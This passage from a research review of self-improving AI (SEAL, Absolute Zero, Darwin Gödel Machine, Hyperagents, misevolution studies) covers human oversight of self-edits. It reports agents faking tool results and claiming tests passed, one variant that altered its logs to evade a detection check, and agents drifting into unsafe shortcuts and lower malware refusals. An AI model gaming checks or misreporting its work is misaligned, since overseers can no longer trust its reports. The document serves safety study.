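Fine-tuning on the raw passage barely helped, with a score of 33.5%. Fine-tuning on self-edits from the model before reinforcement learning raised the score to 39.7%. Training the model with reinforcement learning to write better self-edits raised it to 47.0%, so reinforcement learning added 7.3 points, slightly more than half of the total gain.

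Changing the prompt had an even larger effect. When Zweiger and colleagues used a one-line, human-written instruction asking the untrained model to rewrite the passage in a few different ways, instead of listing implications, accuracy was 49.4%, higher than SEAL's main result after two rounds of reinforcement learning. Asking for a "long list" of implications gave 49.3%. Reinforcement learning had made the self-edits longer and more detailed, so it may have partly taught the model just to write more. The training still improved accuracy with all five prompts they tried, by 2.5 to 11.4 points, and the best combination reached 55.6%.

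### Choosing settings for eight puzzles

The other experiment used ARC, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The model was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about a billion weights and had no special training on ARC.

A self-edit here was a set of training choices. The model decided which of four kinds of extra training example to include, such as rotated or resized grids. It also chose the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, and whether to train on all of the text or only on the answers. It generated 15 self-edits for each of 11 training puzzles, and the outer loop reinforced those that led to a correct solution. Zweiger and colleagues then tested the model on 8 other puzzles, with five self-edits for each. Of these 40 attempts,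 29 (72.5%) succeeded. The success rate was 20% without the reinforcement stage and zero without any adaptation.

Zweiger and colleagues selected puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings, and a hand-made configuration solved all of them. So 72.5% is the rate at which the model chose workable settings for puzzles already known to be solvable, not a score on ARC. The hand-made configuration was the same for every puzzle, so the model could have done well by learning one good default instead of learning to fit the settings to each puzzle. Eight puzzles are too few to tell which of these it learned.

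### The price of an edit

Scoring one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, because the system has to fine-tune and test an entire model. Most other rewards for language models need only a single pass through a network or a comparison with an answer key. Each round of the passage experiment scored each of 250 self-edits three times. This took 750 runs of the inner loop and about six hours on two data-centre chips.

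Later edits also damage earlier ones. In most of their tests, Zweiger and colleagues applied an edit to a fresh copy of the model. In one test, they kept the updates, taught the model eight passages in a row, and retested it on the earlier passages after each. Accuracy on the earlier passages declined gradually but didn't collapse, and the reward used in training did not penalise forgetting.

Later work shows how much the wording of an edit matters. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on twenty invented facts, one after another. One fact was about a metal that melts when cooled. Another model wrote the training texts, so this wasn't a test of SEAL, but the updates were of the same kind. When each text only repeated its fact in two fixed formats, the final model correctly answered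 1% of the questions about earlier facts. When each text gave 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences, it correctly answered 46%.

They then separately varied the wording of one fact and of the ten that followed it. With repetitive later texts, the model still answered 9.0% or 7.8% of questions about the first fact, depending on how that fact had been worded. With varied later texts, it answered 47.8% or 44.2%. The wording of the first fact made no clear difference. How long the model remembers a fact therefore depends mostly on texts written after it has learned that fact.

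Forgotten facts also leave traces. In 54 cases, the model failed every question about a fact it had learned by repetition. Yet in the median case, the sentence stating the fact kept 69% of its boost in probability from training. If a developer tries to make a model forget something harmful, wrong answers about it are therefore weak evidence that it is gone from the weights.

One remedy is to mix exercises for old tasks into the new training data. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) had a frozen copy of the model, taken before the update, write these exercises. As a 4-billion-weight model learned to classify the stance of a text, its accuracy on four unrelated tests fell by 4.34 points on average. When the training data also included exercises for four other tasks, accuracy on the unrelated tests rose by 1.07 points, and the model learned the new task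 just as well. With a fixed number of training examples, though, the exercises took the place of new material, and the model learned less of it.

### Giving the model more of the decision

SEAL's developers chose the form of the self-edit, and the model filled it in. Two follow-ups from 2026 let the model choose more.

In *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), the model lists which of its own layers to update, up to ten at a time. The reward is *r* = *u* − λ*f*, where *u* is accuracy on the new passage, *f* is the average drop in accuracy on earlier passages since the model first learned them, and λ sets how much forgetting counts. During training, the system tries ten lists of layers for each passage and keeps the update with the highest reward. The updated model then chooses layers for the next passage, so each update affects later choices. The outer loop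 therefore evaluates the starting weights by the results of a whole series of updates. Models trained this way learned and retained more than models given ordinary fine-tuning on one passage after another. However, a person can read the list of layer numbers but can infer almost nothing from it about what the model will learn.

Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, let the model write the instruction that turns a passage into training data and choose the accompanying settings. Its best result was 45.1% on SQuAD questions, compared with 50.3% for the strongest instruction written by people. The model also soon began to propose much the same instructions each time. Showing it a record of its best and worst attempts helped for a while, but could also make its proposals repetitive sooner. So far, people are better at designing this part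 of the process, at least for models of this size.

### Temporary updates, self-set problems and sleep

The ARC experiment borrowed its inner loop from test-time training, which in this case makes updates that last for a single puzzle. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) takes the few solved examples that come with a puzzle, hides one at a time, and trains the model to predict it from the others. Fixed rules create more data by flipping, rotating and recolouring the grids. The model trains on the usual loss over these practice examples, without a reward. On 80 ARC puzzles this raised a small model's accuracy from 5% to 29%. The model solved seven fewer puzzles when they all shared one update than when each had its own. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025) also starts again from the same base model for every puzzle,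 which takes 12 or 51 seconds depending on the model, and *ARCANA* (2026) still adapts in this way on a harder version of the benchmark. A bad update in such a system can spoil the answer to one puzzle, but it doesn't carry over to the next.

Unlike SEAL, *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) needs no passages or questions from people. It trains one model both to invent programming problems and to solve them. The model proposes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the true output. The model then has to predict the output from the program and the input, find an input that gives the output, or write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs. Python checks each answer, and a correct one earns a reward of 1.

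The proposer's reward is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the solver's average success rate on a problem, but it is zero if the solver always or never succeeds. Among the remaining problems, the reward is highest for those the solver gets right least often. A problem it solves one time in ten gives a reward of 0.9, while one it solves half the time gives 0.5. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless describe this as favouring moderate difficulty.

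Training began from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. A 7-billion-weight model already specialised in code improved from 56.6% to 61.6% on programming tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics tests, which this training did not target. Its overall average was 1.8 points above that of the best earlier model of its kind, and those earlier models had trained on problems that people selected. "Zero data" refers only to this stage. The starting model had already learned from a vast amount of human text, and people designed the three problem types, the rewards and the checks, including a list of banned software packages. The checks test whether an answer is correct, but not how the model reached it. A version built on a Llama model occasionally produced reasoning that Zhao and colleagues found concerning enough to call for safety-aware training.

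*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn a model's temporary memory into lasting knowledge. It builds on the Hope design, in which some blocks of the network change quickly as the model reads text and others change slowly. Shortly before a fast block has to overwrite what it holds, the model stops taking in new text and "sleeps". In a process called consolidation, the system adds a small set of new weights to the next slower block and uses the model's state before the overwrite as a teacher. The teacher generates text, and the new weights learn to reproduce its behaviour while all the others stay frozen. The fast block changes only after this training.

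The next stage, called dreaming, is a modified version of SEAL. The model writes many candidate training texts, with some randomly chosen parts of the network mixed in for variety. The system selects the most promising texts, tests them on separate copies of the model and gives the same binary reward. On the SQuAD test, the full method scored 48.9%, compared with 46.7% for SEAL. Without dreaming it scored 35.7%, so most of the gain on this test comes from the part it shares with SEAL. The full method reached 80% on ARC, with the same tiny number of puzzles as before.

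A different experiment gives better evidence for consolidation. In it, a model learned to translate two unfamiliar languages, one after the other. When it learned from context alone, it lost most of what it had gained. With three levels of consolidation, it did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately. But because the teacher is the model's own earlier state, consolidation would preserve the model's false beliefs as well as its true ones.

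The four methods differ in how much they still need from people:

| Method | Source of the data | Source of the reward | Does the change persist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | The model, working from a passage or puzzle that people supply | Questions or answers that people supply, put to the updated copy | Yes, if the operator keeps the update |
| Test-time training | The task's own examples, varied by fixed rules | None, only a loss on those examples | No |
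| Absolute Zero | The model, starting from one trivial program | Python's verdict and the solver's success rate | Yes |
| Sleep | The model's own output, based on what it has read | Likeness to its earlier self, then questions that people supply | Yes, partly in newly added weights |

Zweiger and colleagues suggest that SEAL could also work without supplied questions if the model wrote its own while it could still see the passage. That would make SEAL usable on any text, but the model would then write both its training material and the questions that test whether the training worked.

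### What a reviewer can read, and what only a test can show

SEAL seems well suited to human review because it states each change in plain text before making it. Suppose the online shop adopts a new policy of replacing late parcels after ten days and giving a refund only if the replacement also goes missing. The service model reads the policy and writes three sentences to train on. The first two restate the rules on replacements and refunds. The third is that the shop never leaves customers out of pocket when a delivery goes wrong.

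A reviewer can catch errors by comparing these with the policy. The first two sentences are accurate, but the last isn't in the policy, and a careful reviewer would delete it because it might teach the model to offer refunds freely. The reviewer could also catch a factual mistake, a customer's private details, or an instruction that someone had planted in the source document.

But the training text alone doesn't determine how an update changes the model. Cho and colleagues trained a model on the same 1,024 examples at different learning rates. At the lowest rate, the model kept 97% of its previously correct answers on unrelated tests, and at a rate a hundred times higher it kept 33%. A reviewer who read only the examples couldn't have told these two runs apart. Reviewers could also check the learning rate, but the effect still depends on the starting weights, which nobody can read, and on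 any later edits.

The next step is to train a copy and test it. Questions about parcels will show whether the model has learned the policy, but the reviewer will find out whether it has also become more generous about broken goods only if somebody tests for that. Average scores can also hide changes in individual answers. In one of Cho and colleagues' runs, 3.56% of the answers on four unrelated tests went from right to wrong and 3.61% went from wrong to right, so average accuracy rose by 0.05 percentage points. A gate based only on average accuracy would have passed this update. Comparing the two versions answer by answer would have revealed the new errors.

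This leaves three things that a person can reasonably approve: the text, as accurate and permitted; the settings; and a particular set of updated weights, as having passed a stated list of tests. Approval of the text alone becomes outdated when the model changes, as SEAL's rewards do. If a reviewer approves a self-edit on Monday and the system applies it on Tuesday, after several other edits, nobody has tested the resulting model.

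A LoRA update is easy to reverse at first. If the system stores the update separately, removing *BA* restores *W* exactly. Reversal is harder after further edits, because those edits were fitted to a model that included the first update. It is then safer to return to a version saved before that update and repeat the later edits worth keeping.

Reading every edit is also practical only when there are few. One round of SEAL's passage experiment produced 250 self-edits. Absolute Zero's training batches can include up to 192 new problem proposals at every step, and training runs for hundreds of steps. No one could read them all, so a person overseeing such a system can approve only the rules that generate and filter the problems, and then the trained model.

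## Agents that rewrite their own code

SEAL changes a model's weights, but an agent can also improve without changing its weights, by rewriting its scaffold. The change is ordinary code, which a programmer can read, test and delete. Much of this work builds on two systems led by Jenny Zhang. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent edits the code it runs on. In its successor, Hyperagents, the agent can also edit the procedure that decides what to change.

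### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The name comes from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which needs a proof before each rewrite. For most changes to a practical agent, nobody can prove a benefit, since a tool that helps one model may confuse another. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. Each round then goes as follows:

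1. Choose a parent from the archive, which stores every working agent so far.
2. Have a separate language model read the parent's code and the record of a task it failed. This model proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a software engineer.
3. Have the parent carry out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. Test the child on 10 tasks to check that it can still edit code, and then on 50 more. On the harder benchmark, the best children face another 140.
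5. Store the child if its code runs and it can still edit code. Otherwise discard it.

A child doesn't have to beat its parent to enter the archive. Its score matters later, when the system chooses the next parent. Each agent gets a weight

*w* = *s* / (1 + *n*), where *s* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−10(*a* − 0.5))).

Here *a* is the agent's benchmark score between 0 and 1, and *n* is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent's chance of becoming a parent is its share of the total weight. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. With nine such children, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as a childless agent that solves 20% of the tasks. Good agents therefore get more chances at first, but weaker ones always keep some chance, because a weak agent may contain an idea that a later edit makes useful. In one experiment, two of the best agent's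 ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

The first agent could change a file only by overwriting all of it. In one early edit, a child agent added a command that replaces one exact passage and reports an error if the passage is missing or occurs more than once. Many later agents descended from that child. Other edits made the agent try a task several times and then call the model again to pick the best attempt.

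The language model stayed frozen, and the agents couldn't change the diagnosis in the second step or the rules for the archive. Zhang and colleagues imagine agents that also rewrite their own training programs, but they left that to future work.

### What 80 rounds produced

Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems to fix in open-source Python projects, and Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages. Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on a subset of SWE-bench, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark. The best human-designed open-source agent whose results SWE-bench's maintainers had reproduced solved 51.0% of the same SWE-bench tasks. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

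The comparisons between versions of the system will stay useful longer than the scores themselves, which are already out of date. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an improvement from 50.8% to 93.3% on Polyglot, using a newer model and a better starting agent. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, and its Polyglot column covers only the 50 tasks used during the search.

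| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Only the latest working agent is kept | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The third row removes the recursion, because the agent doing the editing never gets better at it. The SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. The other 11 points depended on improved agents making the edits, as did 10 of the 24 points gained on Polyglot. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot varied by only a couple of points, so a difference of 10 is probably more than luck. Recursion therefore contributed to the improvement, but accounted for less than half of it on each benchmark.

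The archive mattered more. Without it, one bad edit handicaps every later agent, and the score on Polyglot didn't improve at all.

The best Polyglot agent solved 38.0% of the 50 search tasks but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. The starting agent had scored almost the same on both, so nearly a third of the apparent gain disappeared on the full benchmark, even though it includes those 50 tasks. Such a drop is expected when picking the best of many agents by their scores on a small set of tasks, because some of the winner's lead comes from luck or a good fit to those tasks.

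Zhang and colleagues also tested the finished agents in new settings. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, about twice the starting agent's share. The agent that had evolved on Polyglot solved 24.5% of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. When they switched the language model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had not been used in the search, the SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of tasks and the starting agent solved 19.0%.

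The Polyglot agent's advantage over the starting agent was far smaller with two other models. It solved 33.3% and 36.8% of tasks, compared with 32.0% and 35.6% for the starting agent. Gains this small suggest that much of the Polyglot scaffold compensated for weaknesses of the one model it evolved with, though Zhang and colleagues count them as further evidence that the improvements carry over between models.

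### Hyperagents: editing the procedure that makes the edits

The Darwin Gödel Machine can get better at improving itself because its tests and its self-edits both require coding. An agent that got better at writing poetry wouldn't become better at changing its own code. Its fixed diagnosis step also suits little besides coding. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to remove both limits in *Hyperagents*.

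A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent changes the program, including its own code. The meta agent can therefore edit much of *f*, the function that turns one version of a system into the next. Its initial instruction is little more than to modify any part of the code. It can read earlier agents and their results, and the scaffold gives it the number of rounds remaining. The archive works as before.

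Zhang and colleagues tested the design on two kinds of task at once. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes the reward function used to train a simulated four-legged robot. During the search the robot had to walk forward, but in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible, which it could do best by jumping. They ran each version five times, for 100 rounds each time. The figures are median scores on tasks not used in the search.

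| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with a diagnosis step that people adapted to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Solution built by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

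The rise from zero on paper review overstates the agent's gain in judgement. The starting agent scored zero because its answers weren't in the required format, so part of the early improvement came from learning that format. One later variant accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time, so guessing would score about half. The gain in judgement is therefore closer to 0.2 than to 0.7. The 95% interval for the final score, 0.590 to 0.750, also includes the score of the human-designed reviewer. The score measures agreement with past decisions, some of which the model may have seen in training, rather than the quality of a review.

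Hyperagents clearly beat the original Darwin Gödel Machine on both tasks, but its lead over the adapted version was not statistically significant. On full Polyglot, its score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the original Darwin Gödel Machine's. The editable procedure thus did about as well as procedures people had designed for each kind of task, without that design work.

In the logged runs, meta agents wrote code, without being told to, that tracked scores across generations and kept a memory of what had worked. In one run, the memory included a note that a change meant to make the reviewer less harsh had gone too far. The next version had accepted 94% of papers, and its accuracy had fallen to 52%. The note then set out stricter rules for the following version. A mistaken diagnosis in such a memory could lead to bad changes in many later generations.

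### Did the improvement procedure get better?

A higher score on a task doesn't settle this. A stronger agent need not have a stronger way of improving, as *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) points out. Zhang and colleagues therefore introduced a separate measure, improvement@*k*:

imp@*k* = (test score of the best agent that meta agent *M* produces in *k* rounds) − (test score of the agent it started from).

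*M* stays fixed during the test. If it could rewrite itself, the result would reflect both its initial ability and what it learned during the test. The best agent is the one with the highest score on separate validation tasks.

Zhang and colleagues used *k* = 50 and a task that the earlier runs had not included, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The original meta agent and agents from the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine scored 0.0, while meta agents that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards scored 0.630. When the two parts were transferred separately, the evolved meta agent scored 0.620 and the evolved task agent scored 0.100. The agents therefore carried over mostly a procedure for making changes, rather than knowledge of the earlier tasks.

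This is good evidence that the procedure improved, but the starting agents again scored zero because of the format of their answers, so part of the 0.630 comes from fixing the format. In most runs, the original meta agent failed to fix even the format in 50 rounds. A run that began with a working grader built by people gives a better indication of how large the improvement was. After 200 rounds, the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark had risen from 56.1% to 60.1%, and its average error had barely changed.

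The advantage also shrank with time. When the meta agents could keep rewriting themselves for 200 rounds, those with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those without it reached 0.610, a difference that could be due to chance. Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement, which is the long-term hope behind the design.

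### What each system may change

In the main experiments, the agents couldn't change the human-written rule for choosing parents. In a preliminary test, the search began with random choice, and the newest agent in the archive could rewrite the rule and apply it. Averaged over paper review and robot rewards, the final score was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the human-written rule. None of the differences was statistically significant. In every run, the agents arrived at some version of a standard method that adds a bonus to the scores of agents with few children.

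This arrangement matters more for control than its scores do, because the newest agent decides which lines continue, and people have had the least time to examine that agent. A rule that happened to favour its own descendants would help to preserve itself, even if those descendants were no good.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each edit responds to one failed task. The Mendel Gödel Machine, another successor from 2026, also compares one agent's attempts at several tasks, or two unrelated agents' attempts at the same task, to diagnose faults in the code. It reached 93.2% on 60 Polyglot tasks, while an earlier successor that used single failures reached 77.9% with the same model, starting agent and number of evaluations. It still changes only the scaffold. Its developers, Liu and colleagues, warn that a bad self-edit can persist in later descendants, and say they did no dedicated safety audit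 of the agents they evolved.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the evaluator itself can change. The system divides its search into periods. During each period, one AI evaluator, such as a code reviewer, stays frozen and grades every agent, while rival evaluators take a fixed exam of cases with known answers, such as code changes that people had accepted or rejected. At the end of the period, a rival replaces the current evaluator only if it beats that evaluator on the exam. When this happens, the system deletes all scores that depended on the old evaluator. On DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark, the resulting agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a version with fixed evaluators.

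| System | Model | Agent's code | Improvement procedure | Parent selection | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Fixed | Editable | Partly editable: the agent that makes edits evolves, but the diagnosis step is fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Hyperagents | Fixed | Editable | Editable | Fixed, except in one test | Fixed |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Fixed | Editable | Partly editable: the agent evolves, but the methods of comparison are fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
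| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Fixed | Editable | Editable | Fixed | Editable, subject to a fixed exam |

People control the system through its fixed parts. A fixed model limits what any scaffold can achieve. A fixed selection rule lets people end a line of descent by removing it from the archive, and a fixed evaluator lets them redirect the search by changing the tests. An editable improvement procedure mainly makes the system harder for them to predict. According to *Beneath the Surface* (2026), a revised procedure in Hyperagents takes effect the next time the system uses it. A child also doesn't need to reach any particular score relative to its parent to enter the archive, so nobody has measured the new procedure before it starts producing agents.

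Zhang and colleagues say they kept the evaluator and the other outer parts fixed partly for safety and to prevent agents from gaming the tests. They also ran the agents' code in isolated containers with no general internet access, limited its time and memory, and logged every change. They concede that such systems could change faster than people can audit them, and that these safeguards may become strained as the systems grow more capable. Yet they also propose removing more of the fixed parts in future work, and extending the idea to the execution environment and eventually the hardware.

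### A higher score without the intended change

In every one of these systems, the score decides which agents have the most descendants. Suppose that each variant's score improves by *g* + *e*, where *g* is the improvement that people intended and *e* is everything else that raises the score, from lucky tasks to loopholes in the test. Selection acts only on the sum. If *g* and *e* vary independently across variants and follow bell curves, then on average the share of a high scorer's lead that comes from *e* is

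var(*e*) / (var(*g*) + var(*e*)),

where var measures how widely each one varies. If they vary equally, half of the lead is unearned. Choosing only the very highest scorers doesn't help, because it raises both parts in proportion. The share also grows as honest improvements become harder to find, since variants then differ less in *g*.

Qualities that the score leaves out are unprotected if they have no effect on it, and selection works against them if they lower it. For example, the online shop's service agent might have a rule in its code to ask a manager before giving a large refund, and the delay might annoy some customers. If the evaluator counts only ratings, a variant without the rule will score higher and have more descendants. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) observes that safety properties in the Darwin Gödel Machine's scaffold have no special status over any other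 property of the code.

An experiment in the appendix of the Darwin Gödel Machine paper shows how a score can fail to measure the intended behaviour. The model sometimes responded to very long inputs by writing out a tool call and an invented result as plain text, without running the tool. It could report, for example, that all tests had passed when it had run none. Zhang, Hu and colleagues tried to evolve agents that didn't do this by replacing the coding score with one from 0 to 2 that rewarded first the absence of invented results and then the use of real tools. An automatic check searched the agent's records for invented results.

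Over 150 rounds, the system found two promising variants. One scored 1.67 by getting better at noticing and removing invented results. The other reached a perfect 2.0 after two edits, but it left the underlying problem in place. It had changed how the agent recorded its tool use, so the check for invented results could no longer detect them. The agents had been told not to change that part of the records, and they couldn't see the check's code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that such workarounds were more common when the code was visible.

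The evaluator in this experiment was fixed, and no agent altered it, but it relied on records that the agents' own editable code produced. An agent could therefore influence its evaluation by changing that code, even though the last column of the table lists the evaluator as "fixed". A log kept by the isolated environment, outside the agent's code, would have been harder to affect.

People caught the problem because the change was a short piece of code they could read. The experiment was small, with three test tasks per agent, so it can't show how often such problems happen. In the main experiments, the diagnosing model could see the benchmark's official tests, which might have allowed it to build answers into the agents. Zhang, Hu and colleagues read through logs and code changes and found no sign of this.

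### Could safety be part of the score?

Zhang, Hu and colleagues reply that a system like theirs could develop better safeguards, or make itself more transparent, if it were also evaluated on safety and transparency. They admit that making the system keep such safeguards might be hard. One option they mention is a part of the system that no agent can modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest.

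The paper's appendix offers a small test of this reply, because the score used there was meant solely to measure honest use of tools. The search found a variant that partly solved the problem, but a variant that evaded the check scored higher. Without human intervention, the system would therefore have favoured the wrong variant.

A more careful evaluator avoids that failure. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly edit programs that carry out requests only for users with permission, usually to make the programs cheaper to run. The tests kept their own record of what each program did, so no edit could change the evidence. They also checked that the program still completed permitted requests, so it couldn't pass by refusing everything.

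One way to save money was to remember that a user had permission and check again only when the user's access token changed. This was safe under the original rules and passed every test. The researchers then changed the rules so that someone else could withdraw a user's permission without changing the token. The cheaper program kept acting for users who had lost permission.

The researchers followed 48 search histories built from existing software, including the Darwin Gödel Machine's own functions for choosing parents and updating the archive. In 22 of them, the search kept selecting an unsafe program even though the archive also contained a correct one. The unsafe program ranked higher because its score came from tests under the old rules. When the researchers reran the tests and updated the scores, none of the 48 histories selected an unsafe program on those tests. On new tests that combined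 events differently, 3 still did, compared with 25 with the old scores.

Detecting a failure didn't always fix it either. In 14 cases, the running program and both proposed replacements failed the safety tests. Keeping the current program therefore left an unsafe one running, but going back to the original restored safety in all 14 cases. Programs could be kept safe without losing the benefits of the search. In the study's main comparison, programs chosen with full testing were all correct at the end and cost over 43% less to run, excluding the cost of the tests.

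These programs were small and had a precise definition of a safe action, which is the easiest case for including safety in the score. Even here, it worked only when the tests matched current conditions and failing them determined which program ran. The 3 remaining failures came from situations the original tests didn't cover.

An evaluator that improves along with the agents might close some of these gaps. Iacob and colleagues found that their AI reviewers of scientific papers were too lenient towards AI-written ones. They collected AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted, and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. This produced a reviewer equally strict with papers by people and by AI. But the researchers already knew about the bias and designed the extra test to correct it. The fixed exam consists of past human decisions, so an evaluator can pass it while missing a kind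 of harm that the people making those decisions never considered.

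## Experiments on drift during self-improvement

Shao and colleagues tested whether self-improving agents become less safe in ways their task scores don't measure. In existing systems, they examined the safety of each of the four parts they divide an agent into: model, memory, tools and workflow. They call the harmful cases "misevolution", which needs no attacker and can happen while an agent gets better at its job. For example, the coding agent in their memory experiment improved from solving 46% of 50 software problems to solving 60%.

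### Self-training on harmless problems

Shao and colleagues studied changes in weights using four models trained with Absolute Zero, in which a model sets and solves its own programming problems. They sent harmful requests to each model before and after this training, and automatic judges assessed whether the answers were safe. The share of safe answers fell for every model on all three sets of requests. On the largest set, of about 21,000 requests, it fell by 5.7 to 9.4 percentage points, too much to be explained by chance. The two models specialised in code also received 160 requests for malicious software. Their refusal rates fell from 31.3% to 0.6% and from 32.5% to 5.0% after self-training.

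SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising on increasingly difficult tasks, also became less safe. Its rate of unsafe outcomes on 140 risky tasks rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. After self-training, it went along with a request to put a horrific picture into an ordinary video to startle viewers. Unsafe outcomes rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on tasks involving phishing websites, but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on tasks involving CAPTCHAs (tests meant to keep out automated users). The figures for individual categories are rough because each category had about 14 tasks.

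To find out when safety declines, Shao and colleagues ran Absolute Zero on two models for 200 steps and tested them every 10 steps. Safety trended downwards throughout, without a sudden collapse.

The models had set themselves ordinary programming problems with nothing harmful in them, so Shao and colleagues looked for a cause in the training method. They collected the correct solutions from one model's practice and fine-tuned the original model on them, without reinforcement learning. Its share of safe answers fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after the usual self-training. They suggest that pressure to do well on tasks weakens safety training, which other researchers have found to be shallow. The experiment shows that harmless data can reduce safety even without reinforcement learning. It is weaker evidence that pressure to do well is the cause, because the two methods may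 have changed the weights by different amounts.

Some of the Absolute Zero models also began as base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't had the later training that teaches a model to refuse, so they had little safety training to lose. A base model may give a safe answer only because it is too muddled to give a useful one. If self-training makes it better at following instructions, its safety score can fall even though it hasn't lost any safeguards. A model with 70 billion weights that trained on planning tasks it generated itself is a better test, because it had already been trained as an assistant, and its safety score also fell.

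### Lessons stored in memory

The largest fall in refusals came from an experiment that did not change the model's weights. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent, built on a model with 480 billion weights, work on 50 software problems for three rounds and write down strategies that had helped. They then gave the model 160 requests for malicious software, with and without these notes in its input. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the notes and 54.4% with them. The share of requests that led to what the judge counted as a successful attack rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

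The remaining quarter of the answers were neither clear refusals nor successful attacks. The scoring guide has grades for code that is irrelevant, incomplete or of poor quality, so a 45-point fall in refusals doesn't mean that the agent wrote working malware 45% more often. The prompt also changed along with the notes. The original only described the model as a helpful coding assistant, while the later one also encouraged it to learn from previous successes and use their strategies. That encouragement may have caused some of the change, but no run combined the new wording with an empty memory to show how much.

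Counting refusals can't capture the harm in the refund example, because nobody asks the service agent for anything wrong. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases of this kind, set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the agent received a new request along with records of three past successes and three past failures, in which a bad shortcut had earned good ratings. Without the records, none of the seven models tested took the shortcut. With them, GPT-5 behaved badly in 14 of the 40 cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39, in one of three runs. In one case, a user had been shot. Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing, which had pleased earlier patients, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 told the user to call the emergency services, even though such advice had received low ratings.

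These cases show that capable models will follow a misleading record. They can't show how often an agent would create such a record on its own, because people wrote the records for these cases.

A simulation came closer to that question. A customer service agent dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds and stored their ratings. Every 10 rounds, the researchers tested it on 10 requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a reliable way to please people.

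This was one simulated history, scored on 10 requests at a time. The explanation comes from reading the logs, and nobody replayed the run without the high rating to see whether the change would still happen. The ratings may also have been unusually perverse. The paper's appendix prints instructions for a simulated customer who gives a high score only if a salesperson lies about a drone. Tests with raters like that don't show how quickly an agent would go wrong with real customers.

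### Tools and workflows

An agent can write a tool for one job and later reuse it on another where it is dangerous. For example, a program that unpacks archive files may work well on the user's own archives but overwrite files elsewhere on the computer if someone sends an archive containing a malicious file path. Shao and colleagues built 25 pairs of tasks like this, each with a harmless task followed by a risky one, and gave them to agents based on eight models. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. In 34.5% of the second tasks, the agent had written a flawed tool, and in another 31% it used a sound tool carelessly.

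The experiment didn't test agents on the second task without a stored tool, so it can't show that reuse made them less safe. They might have written equally insecure code from scratch. The results are evidence that agents store and reuse insecure code, but they are not evidence of drift.

Agents also take in tools from outside. The researchers made 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies of eight popular open-source projects, then asked models to package them as tools. The most careful model declined 7.28% of the samples, and the least careful declined 0.27%. But the researchers had told the models to rely mainly on each project's description and to treat the code as a reference, which made the hidden code easier to miss. When the researchers asked the models to judge first whether the project was safe, the most careful model declined 69.0% of the samples.

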